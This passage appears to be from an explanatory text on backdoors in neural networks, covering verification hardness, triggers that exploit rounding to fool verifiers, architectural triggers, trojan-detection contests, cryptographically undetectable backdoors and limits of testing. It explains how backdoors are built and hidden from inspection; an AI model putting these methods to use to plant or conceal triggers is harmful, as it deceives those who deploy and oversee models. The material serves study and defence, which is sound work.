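and build a network whose inputs are A, B, C and D, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons compute each "or" and "not", and the output counts how many of the three brackets are true. Whether any input makes the output 3 is then the same question as whether the puzzle has a solution. (It does, for instance when B and C are true.) Four variables allow only 16 combinations, but each further variable doubles the number. The best known methods need far fewer steps than there are combinations, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

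The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. One of them concerned inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false. The part of the network meant to exclude them let them all through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer, and that it becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The component that lets ordinary weights hold an "if" is therefore also the one that makes their consequences hard to compute.

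NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that we should not expect a verifier that is fast on every network and every property, but a particular network may still be easy to check. It also doesn't give someone planting a logic bomb a way to produce a hard-to-check network on demand while knowing its trigger. For that, they would need problems that are typically hard and have a solution known only to their maker, as in cryptography.

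Katz and colleagues found that verification can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. They checked 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when an intruding aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four. It needed about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the possible number, because settling about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

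Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in the 2025 contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the next contest ranked thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The problems in the later contest ranged from the same collision-avoidance networks to VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million weights, though inclusion does not mean that any tool proved much about a network. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because over a small enough range of inputs most ReLUs cannot change state, so even a large network behaves almost linearly there. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

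### Which property to verify

A faster verifier would still need a precise statement of the property to prove. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and everyone agrees that a close aircraft on a collision course is not "clear of conflict". Nobody can write a formula for all pictures of stop signs, so researchers usually check instead whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of one particular image changes by at most a small amount, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

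A proof of this kind would not cover the toy trigger, because drawing the x in a dark corner changes each of five pixels from 0 to 1, ten times the permitted amount. If the recipient raises the limit to 1, the range includes every possible image. The property then fails even for a network without a logic bomb, because some of those images are real speed-limit signs.

The recipient could get further by guessing the form of the trigger. If he guesses that it fits in a patch of three by three pixels, there are 676 positions for the patch and 512 ways to fill it, so he can test all 346,112 versions of a stop sign without a verifier. A patch of five by five gives about 19 billion versions, and one of ten by ten gives about 5 × 10^32, for which he would need a verifier. None of these checks would find a trigger that consists of a colour cast, a pair of glasses or one particular photograph. A network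 trained honestly may also fail some of them, because it can contain natural trojans.

### The gap between the proof and the running network

Even a proof about the right inputs can be wrong about the network that actually runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the usual double precision, a number has about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10^17 gives 10^17 again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

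10^17 + 1 − 10^17 = 0, but 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 = 1

Zombori and colleagues built a switch that relied on a difference in rounding between the running network and the verifier. They added a few neurons to a convolutional network for handwritten digits. The trigger was a brightness above 0.05 in the top left pixel, which is completely dark in every image in the dataset. When the trigger was present, one neuron had to add a huge positive number, an equally huge negative number and 1. The running network added the 1 last and got 1, which made it raise every predicted digit by one. The verifier, MIPVerify, passed the sum to a general-purpose solver, which lost the 1 to rounding and got 0, so the verifier treated the switch as always off.

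MIPVerify is a complete verifier, so it should always be able to decide whether a property holds. The researchers asked whether any change of at most 0.1 per pixel could make the network misclassify a test image. The trigger was well within this limit, so the true answer was yes for every image. MIPVerify reported yes for 4.38 per cent of them, the same figure as for the untampered network.

A simple remedy for the attack is to make tiny random changes to the weights. When Zombori and colleagues changed each weight by up to a billionth of its value, the accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent, but the two huge numbers no longer cancelled exactly. In about half of such trials, the switch stayed off permanently. In one trial where it still worked, the verifier now found the problem for 98.3 per cent of the test images.

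Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond one verifier's rounding errors. Some verifiers account for rounding and give reliable bounds on what the network would do in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this is not enough, because the deployed network rounds and so can compute a different function. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a network that contains this sum can behave differently depending on the arithmetic the computer uses. That arithmetic can then trigger a backdoor without any particular image. Their backdoored networks misled every verifier they tested.

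More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, since it only describes the ideal network more exactly. The verifier would have to model the precision and order of operations on the actual device, which Szász and colleagues argue would take much more computation. On parallel hardware, the order can even vary from one run to the next. The organisers of the 2026 competition addressed a milder form of this problem by checking every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for other implementations.

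### Triggers in the architecture

Someone who distrusts the weights can discard them, keep the architecture and retrain from random starting values. This removes anything the old weights held, but the architecture also helps determine what the network computes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the trigger in the architecture. In AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, they replaced a pooling layer, which shrinks its input by averaging neighbouring values, with a version that also received the original image through an extra connection.

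In the simplest variant, the trigger is a block of nine white pixels. Pixel values p range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the altered layer first computes (e^p − 1)^10, which is about 224 for white, 0 for mid-grey and 0.01 for black. It then takes the smallest value in each three-by-three area, which is large only if all nine pixels are white, and adds it to the layer's normal output. None of these steps has a weight that training could change. A white wall would also set off this detector, so a second version requires both white and black pixels in the same small area, as in a checkerboard.

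They tested the second version in VGG-11, another standard classifier. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, its accuracy was 80.2 per cent without the checkerboard and 10.0 per cent with it, which is what random guessing would give. They then reset all the weights and trained the network on a collection of faces. This removed triggers planted in the weights, as expected, but the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance.

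The planter gives up some control in exchange for this persistence. He doesn't know what the new weights will be, so he can cause errors but cannot choose the wrong answer in the same way. The detector also has to produce no signal on nearly all ordinary images, because training can otherwise adjust the later layers to cancel it. An architecture is also short enough to read, so anyone who looks for the extra connection from the image to a late layer can see it. However, Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that people often copy published designs without checking them, and that slightly different versions of standard architectures are already in circulation.

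### What researchers have found inside trojaned networks

Weights are partly interpretable. Researchers who know the trigger can often find the neurons or the direction in the activations that respond to it, as Gu and colleagues did for the road-sign stickers. Two experiments on language models by Reese and colleagues show how much this knowledge helps. In the first, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise from a model's activations when a known trojan was active. At the best layer for each trojan, the probe's median score was 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

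In the second experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features that nobody has to specify in advance. People could interpret some of the features, such as one that responded to words about quantity. The researchers then compared the features that were active with and without the trigger, but a harmless control word produced similar differences, so they could not conclude that the tool had found the trojan.

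The best test of interpretability tools on a convolutional network with unknown triggers comes from a contest at a conference on trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network containing 16 trojans and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some triggers were patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face. Others were natural features, such as a fork in the scene, or styles, such as an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture.

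For twelve of the trojans, each entry had to produce pictures or captions to help people recognise the trigger. A hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best of nine earlier methods had reached 49 per cent, and an entry by Yun and colleagues beat that.

Reese and colleagues give detailed results for another entry, FEUD, which had the second-highest average in the competition. FEUD first searches for an image patch that makes the network classify pictures as the target class. It then uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and an image generator to turn the patch and the description into a more recognisable image.

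| Kind of trigger | Share of people who recognised each trigger with FEUD | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley face 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

Results vary widely around the averages, and for styles they are no better than guessing. FEUD may fail on styles because it finds what an ordinary member of the class looks like instead of the planted trigger. For example, the jaguar-skin style made the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD described a dog standing in grass. Other entries also did badly on styles. Casper and colleagues conclude that current tools can help people find patches and natural features, while style triggers "remain elusive".

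The other four triggers were secret, and competitors could use any means to identify them. Two of the five entries named all four correctly: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is impressive, particularly since the triggers worked only 18 to 40 per cent of the time. For one of these entries, Nicolson measured how strongly thousands of words influenced each target class, then looked for words that influenced the trojaned network but not an untampered one trained on the same photographs.

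The competitors had advantages that few recipients have. They knew that the network contained trojans and which class each one led to, and they could compare it with an untampered network. The triggers were also things people can name. It is unclear what these tools would show for a logic bomb like the one in the skin-cancer system, which responded to a single patient's photograph.

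## Can a logic bomb be provably undetectable?

If one tool fails to find a trigger, a better one might still succeed, unless there is a proof that no tool can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind, using methods from cryptography. In its example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a network that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the network approves the loan.

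The bank may be unable to detect such a backdoor even if it can inspect every weight. But the proofs cover only some kinds of network, and they depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of the honest training program, Train. It produces a network h̃ and a secret key bk, which the planter keeps. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a triggered input x′ that the network puts in the other class. With two classes, written +1 and −1, the requirement is

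h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where x′ = Activate(x; bk) and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

The second condition limits how far x′ may be from x. Unlike a yellow sticker, the trigger can differ from one input to the next, so someone who sees one triggered input doesn't necessarily learn how to make another.

To picture undetectability, suppose that a referee tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and hands the network to a tester, who has to say which program produced it. Guessing at random gives the right answer half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no practical tester does noticeably better. In symbols, every practical testing program A must satisfy

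|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

where h comes from Train and an output of 1 means "this network has a backdoor". The number n measures the level of security, much like the length of a password. The right-hand side stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. "Practical" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Cryptographers call two sources that meet this standard computationally indistinguishable.

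A tester can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger, since any reliable difference from an honestly trained network is enough, including lower accuracy. An undetectable backdoor must therefore leave accuracy on ordinary inputs practically unchanged.

The result also depends on how much the tester can see. In the black-box version, he can only send inputs to the network and look at its answers. In the white-box version, he has the architecture and all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also includes the training data in this access. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker version, in which the tester sees only averages such as the expected error. A recipient who checks only held-out accuracy is roughly in that position.

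### A checksum as the trigger

The first construction works with any network. The planter adds a component that computes a checksum, a short summary of the input, like the check digit on a bank card. If the checksum matches a secret value, the component overrides the network's answer.

For the toy sign classifier, the checksum could record whether each of the 28 rows has an odd or even number of bright pixels. The planter picks a secret pattern of 28 odds and evens at random. An image that matches the pattern in every row triggers the bomb, and one other pixel then determines the class. Any given image matches in each row with probability ½, so it matches in all of them with probability 2^−28, or about one in 268 million. But the planter can make any image match by changing one pixel in each row that doesn't, which takes 14 changes on average and at most 28.

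A computer could try 268 million images, so someone planting a real logic bomb would need more groups of pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a number such as 2,048, which lowers the chance of an accidental match to about one in 3 × 10^616, and a tester who relies on queries would never find a triggered image at those odds.

The construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can see the extra component and the secret pattern in it. The trigger is also easy to copy, because a person who knows how the pixels are grouped can work out the whole pattern from one triggered image.

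### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues remove the second weakness by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. The owner signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature against the message with a public verification key. In a secure scheme, no practical forger can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of the forger's choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be.

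The altered network reads every input as three parts (w, y, σ). Most of the input is the message w, a single bit y encodes the answer the planter wants, and the remaining bits σ are the place for a signature. The network then computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In a photograph, y and σ could occupy the lowest-order bits of some of the brightness values. Nobody would see a value change from 142 to 143. A 512-bit signature, a common length, would need only 512 of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

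If a tester finds an input on which the original network h and the altered network h̃ disagree, that input must contain a valid signature σ of (w, y), because the networks otherwise compute the same answer. The tester doesn't have the signing key, so he has forged a signature. Any fast method for finding such inputs would therefore also forge signatures quickly, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure.

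The argument still holds if the tester has all the weights and finds the verification key among them. The tester can then learn exactly what condition a triggered input must meet and still be unable to produce such an input. This differs from Davis Lu's lockout, which anyone who read his code could have worked out how to set off.

He can, however, see that the network checks signatures, which no untampered sign classifier would do. The construction is undetectable only in the black-box sense, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking component. They show that one signature scheme fits into four layers, using sine functions alongside simple threshold units. They think the result looks more like a trained network, but they could not prove that the check is hidden.

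The black-box result alone limits what anyone can certify by querying a network. Even if a training method guaranteed networks without adversarial examples, the signature construction could turn such a network into one in which every input has an adversarial example, and no practical tester could tell the two apart by querying them. Any practical query-based test that passes the first network must therefore almost always pass the second.

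Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a network from further training by combining three copies of it through a majority vote. The units output only 0 or 1, and changing any single weight can affect at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same. The slope of the error with respect to every weight is therefore zero, and training on any data leaves the network unchanged. A recipient could notice this protection by looking at the architecture, where the three copies are visible, or by trying to retrain the network.

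### Triggers that customers cannot copy

If Snoogle used the checksum, its first customers could compare their altered applications, work out the secret pattern and resell it. A signature is valid only for the application it signs, so a thousand customers could pool their applications and still be unable to sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers. Both have the network h̃, but only the second can request triggered versions of as many inputs as he likes. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the network puts in different classes, and the second attacker may not reuse a triggered input he has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker has practically no advantage over the first. The comparison is necessary because most networks have ordinary adversarial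 examples, which either attacker might find without the backdoor.

The proof shows that the first attacker can imitate the second. He generates his own keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the network with his own, and signs as many inputs as he wants. If these examples help him find a new pair, that pair cannot depend on a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. It must exploit the underlying network h, so it also works on Snoogle's version.

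### Tampering only with the random numbers

A white-box backdoor has to survive inspection of every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for methods in which the first layer keeps the random weights it starts with and training sets only the last layer. One such method, called random Fourier features, produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sgn( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

where sgn gives +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Each g_i is a list of random weights, one per pixel, from the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Each b_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and training chooses only the w_i.

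The planter changes only how the training program draws the g_i. He picks a secret key k, a list of numbers as long as the input, and draws each g_i so that g_i · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, he adds k to the input. This shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. Half a turn reverses a cosine's sign, so every term in the sum changes sign and the class changes.

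For example, take an input with two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.1), the key k = (1, 1) and b = 0:

| Weights g | g · k | Cosine for x | Cosine for x + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1.2), tampered | 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| (−0.9, 0.4), tampered | −0.5 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| (0.5, 0.3), untampered | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

If each unit had two weights, a tester could plot the tampered weights and see that they all lie on a few parallel lines. With hundreds of weights, the lines become thin parallel sheets, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes, stacked in a direction that only the planter knows. If the key covers 400 pixels, its length is about 40 and the sheets are 1/40 apart, while the weights typically range over a distance of 1 or 2. From almost any other direction, the sheets blur together and the weights look like ordinary random numbers.

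Finding the sheets is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Other researchers had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers base encryption on these lattice problems because they expect them to remain hard even for quantum computers. A fast detector for the backdoor would give a fast quantum method for solving them on every lattice, including the hardest ones. The NP-completeness of verification does not guarantee that a planted backdoor is hard to detect.

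The bank could therefore demand proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored network, unless it also controlled the random numbers. But this backdoor is very easy to copy, because anyone who has both the original and triggered versions of an input can subtract one from the other to get the key.

The second white-box construction uses a single hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights. The network returns +1 if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. The planter draws the weights with slightly more variance in one secret direction, which involves only a few pixels. Adding a multiple of that direction to the input triggers the backdoor.

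Here the protection depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people is acquainted, and someone then secretly makes 50 of them all acquainted with each other. No known fast method reliably detects such a group when its size is far below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 in this example. If no such method exists, no fast method can reliably detect the extra variance either.

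### How much power the key gives

A backdoor can be undetectable but of little use. In the ReLU network, a unit's average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its weighted sum, so an ordinary input of length 1 gives an average of 0.4. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the weights' variance is 2 in the secret direction and 1 in all others. Adding a step of length 2 in the secret direction raises the variance of the sum to about 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 and the average to 1.2, which triggers the backdoor. The same step in another direction gives an average of only 0.89. But a step of length 2.4 in almost any direction gives 1.04, so someone without the key needs only a slightly larger change to trigger the backdoor.

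Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make a stronger objection to the cosine construction. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the planter's, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This is likely because moving an input by a distance of 1 in a random direction typically shifts each cosine by about a whole turn, and by a different amount for each unit, so the new answer has little to do with the old one. The planter's key has a length of at least 2.

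Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do. But they based the comparison on a general estimate for classifiers, not on the best attack on this particular kind of network. The objection doesn't affect their proof of undetectability, but it means that Snoogle could sell little that natural adversarial examples don't already provide.

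### What the proofs leave out

Neither white-box proof applies to a convolutional network trained in the usual way, because both require the first layer to keep its random values and training changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The first filters of a convolutional network are also small. A three-by-three filter for grey images has nine weights, and a hidden direction in nine dimensions would be easy to find.

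Size matters because the guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what happens as n grows, not how secure a network of a given size is. The cosine construction allows the planter to use a key that covers only about √D of an image's D numbers. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that is 28 numbers, and lattice problems in 28 dimensions are easy. For the colour photograph with 150,528 numbers, it is 388, and the lattice problem is much harder. A planter who wants a less visible trigger has to accept weaker security.

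The assumptions could also be false, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, let alone that lattice problems are hard. But that possibility gives a recipient little reason to feel safe, because much of the world's encryption would fail too if the assumptions were false. Bogdanov and colleagues add that neural networks, despite their success elsewhere, have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme.

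None of these guarantees applies to a trigger that a provider plants with mislabelled images, as in the road-sign experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to be usually detectable, because they tend to leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

### Hiding the trigger by obfuscation

The signature backdoor would be undetectable in the white-box sense if the planter could make the checking component unreadable. A cryptographic tool for this, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a circuit (a program made of "and", "or" and "not" operations) into a form that computes the same thing but is very hard to understand. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no practical tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

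Goldwasser and colleagues considered this tool but thought its guarantee was too weak. A backdoored network gives different outputs from an honestly trained one on some inputs, and an obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) dealt with both problems.

They dealt with the second by assuming that an honest provider also obfuscates its networks, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. The provider trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The tester then has to distinguish an obfuscated honest network from an obfuscated one with a backdoor.

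To address the first difficulty, the construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that nobody can practically tell from a truly random one. The planter picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output in the circuit. An input triggers the backdoor if its low-order bits contain both a seed that produces the stored string and a valid signature.

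If the stored string were truly random instead, the trigger could almost certainly never fire. With 128-bit seeds, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2^−128. When no seed fits, the circuit gives the same output as the honest one on every input, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The tester also cannot tell a random string from the planter's string, so he cannot tell the planter's network from the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that an NP-complete logical puzzle could not replace the generator, because such puzzles are only known to be hard in the worst case.

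The method works on networks from any training procedure, and the triggers cannot be copied. However, it requires a great deal of computation, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The resulting network is also a translated circuit, so a recipient who had ordered a convolutional architecture would see at once that it was something else and could refuse it, even without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

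### Recent results for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues do not use obfuscation, and their networks can have many layers. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, say from 10,000 numbers to 100. The later layers can be trained freely, provided that small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, and large changes in their input never cause very small ones.

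This backdoor does the opposite of the usual one by making two very different inputs look almost the same to the network. The key is a pattern z, with a +1 or −1 for each input number, that the first layer reduces to almost nothing, so adding z to an input hardly affects the output. The planter chooses z first and then draws the random weights so that each weighted sum of z is close to zero. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's internal representations of a boot and its altered version were much closer together than those of two ordinary pictures of boots.

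A long enough input has so many patterns of +1s and −1s that nearly every honest random matrix also compresses some of them to almost nothing. The planter differs from everyone else only in knowing one of these patterns, which serves as the key. Even a tester with unlimited computing time gains little, because he would find such patterns in honest networks too. If we ignore constants and logarithms, his advantage in this example is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so he would be right at most 55 per cent of the time. Anyone without the key would have to solve an infeasibly hard lattice problem to find a pattern that works nearly as well. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest developer could use the same kind of key to prove ownership of a network.

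An ordinary convolutional network also falls outside this result, because it starts with small trained filters instead of one large random matrix. Two other papers address more realistic networks, but under different assumptions and without a guarantee against testers with unlimited computing time. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a computational undetectability result for already-trained image classifiers, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor in the network's internal activations and reports that it withstood several defences.

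Undetectability is harder to prove for trained networks because nobody can specify the distribution of honestly trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the weights of the single random layer in the 2022 constructions came from a known distribution, which gave a natural standard for comparison. With several trained layers, the planter's signal also has to pass through weights that depend on one another.

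### When a defender can recognise a triggered input

All these testers have only the network. A defender who also has the suspicious input is in a better position. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
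3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* of the same type, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could pick two classifiers that differ only on an input of his choice, the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. The results do not directly cover an attacker who decides on a particular sticker in advance, because his trigger is not random.

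The defender can check whether a suspicious input triggers a backdoor by training new classifiers. He draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the classifier he received, and trains a new classifier on them. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the new classifier learns the behaviour without the backdoor. He repeats this with new samples and flags the suspicious input if most of the new classifiers label it differently from the one he received.

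Whether this works depends on how flexible the type of classifier is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which classifiers of that type can assign every possible combination of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and that no defender can otherwise. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender in their argument can use samples of 200,000 and succeed at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

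Large networks are far more flexible. If the VC dimension were 138 million, the number of weights in VGG-16, the same argument would guarantee 95 per cent only for backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 40 billion, and would need samples of more than 8 billion inputs. These are worst-case figures, and the idea can work much better in practice. In the distillation experiments described earlier, students trained on clean images almost never picked up artificial triggers from their teachers.

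The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast method can learn the type of classifier from examples. But they prove that no fast defence exists for circuits in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker takes a circuit that gives a random-looking answer to each input, reverses its answer at x*, and obfuscates the result. Even a defender who knows that x* is the suspicious input may be unable to work out the original answer. Large networks can imitate any circuit, so no fast defence can work for all of them either, though Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation.

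A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how a classifier reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives the answer at the end of a branch. If the inputs are random bits, a branch with 21 tests applies to only about one input in two million, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a 0.05 per cent chance of reaching one that long. But a tree altered to give a different answer for only one input in several trillion almost always needs such a branch for the trigger. The defender can count the tests applied to each input and raise the alarm when there are too many, without training anything.

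The equivalent for a neural network would be to look for units that are almost always inactive, like the toy x detector. An example by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper, shows how a planter could avoid this. Compare the formulas

D and C

(((A or (D and B)) and B) or (D and C)) and C

They disagree only when A, B and C are true and D is false. The second formula can be extended to any number of variables and still differ from the simple one on a single input. Yet every "and" and "or" in it receives each combination of true and false on at least one in eight random inputs, so none is unusually inactive. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the exception. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence for formulas, but they have few examples of defences that examine a classifier's internal steps, and none for convolutional networks.

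## What can tests with labelled data reveal, and what can they not?

Few recipients have the tools to examine a network's internal steps, but most can run it on images whose correct answers they know. Such a test gives a good estimate of how often the network is wrong on similar images, but it can miss a logic bomb that responds only to images unlike those tested.

### What held-out accuracy estimates

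Suppose the test images are a random sample from one source, such as a car's camera, and the network misclassifies a share e of all the images that source produces. With n test images, the measured error rate typically differs from e by about √(e(1 − e)/n). If a sign classifier has an error rate of 3 per cent and is tested on 10,000 images, the difference is typically about 0.17 percentage points, so the recipient should expect about 300 errors, give or take 17.

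The error rate is an average in which each kind of image counts in proportion to how often it turns up. If a share p of the images contains a trigger, then

e = (1 − p) × e_clean + p × e_triggered

If the trigger appears in one image in a million and always causes an error, it raises e from 0.03 to 0.03000097. The recipient would need about 30 billion test images before the typical sampling error was as small as that difference. In practice, then, the average error rate cannot reveal such a rare trigger. A test would reveal it only if a triggered image turned up and somebody noticed it.

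### The chance of meeting the trigger

One random image lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a test with no triggered failures. If the trigger always causes a failure, the limit is the value of p at which a test of n images would miss it 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

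Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without severing a bile duct can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 1 in 100.

For a network that shows no triggered failure in 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03 per cent, or three images in 10,000. Rarer triggers can easily escape a test of that size:

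| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 10,000 images include it | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 1 in 268 million (the 28-row checksum) | 0.004% | 800 million |

A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second gets through 3 million in 50 minutes. At five seconds an image, one person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to label them.

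The table also makes the generous assumption that the tester would recognise a triggered failure. A classifier with an error rate of 3 per cent makes about 90,000 ordinary errors on 3 million images, and the trigger adds about three. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the labels alone cause 3,000 apparent errors. A tester who only counts errors will learn nothing about the trigger, even though the test included it.

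### When an adversary chooses the moment

Engineers had already run into the limits of testing with software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If the system only just met this standard, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

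Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the tester has no other grounds for a judgement, their answer for the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Software that nobody has sabotaged can therefore contain faults that only very rare conditions trigger.

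Image classifiers are easier to test than flight controls, because they can work through stored images much faster than the images would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to their standard in 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust their equipment and their way of deciding which answers are right.

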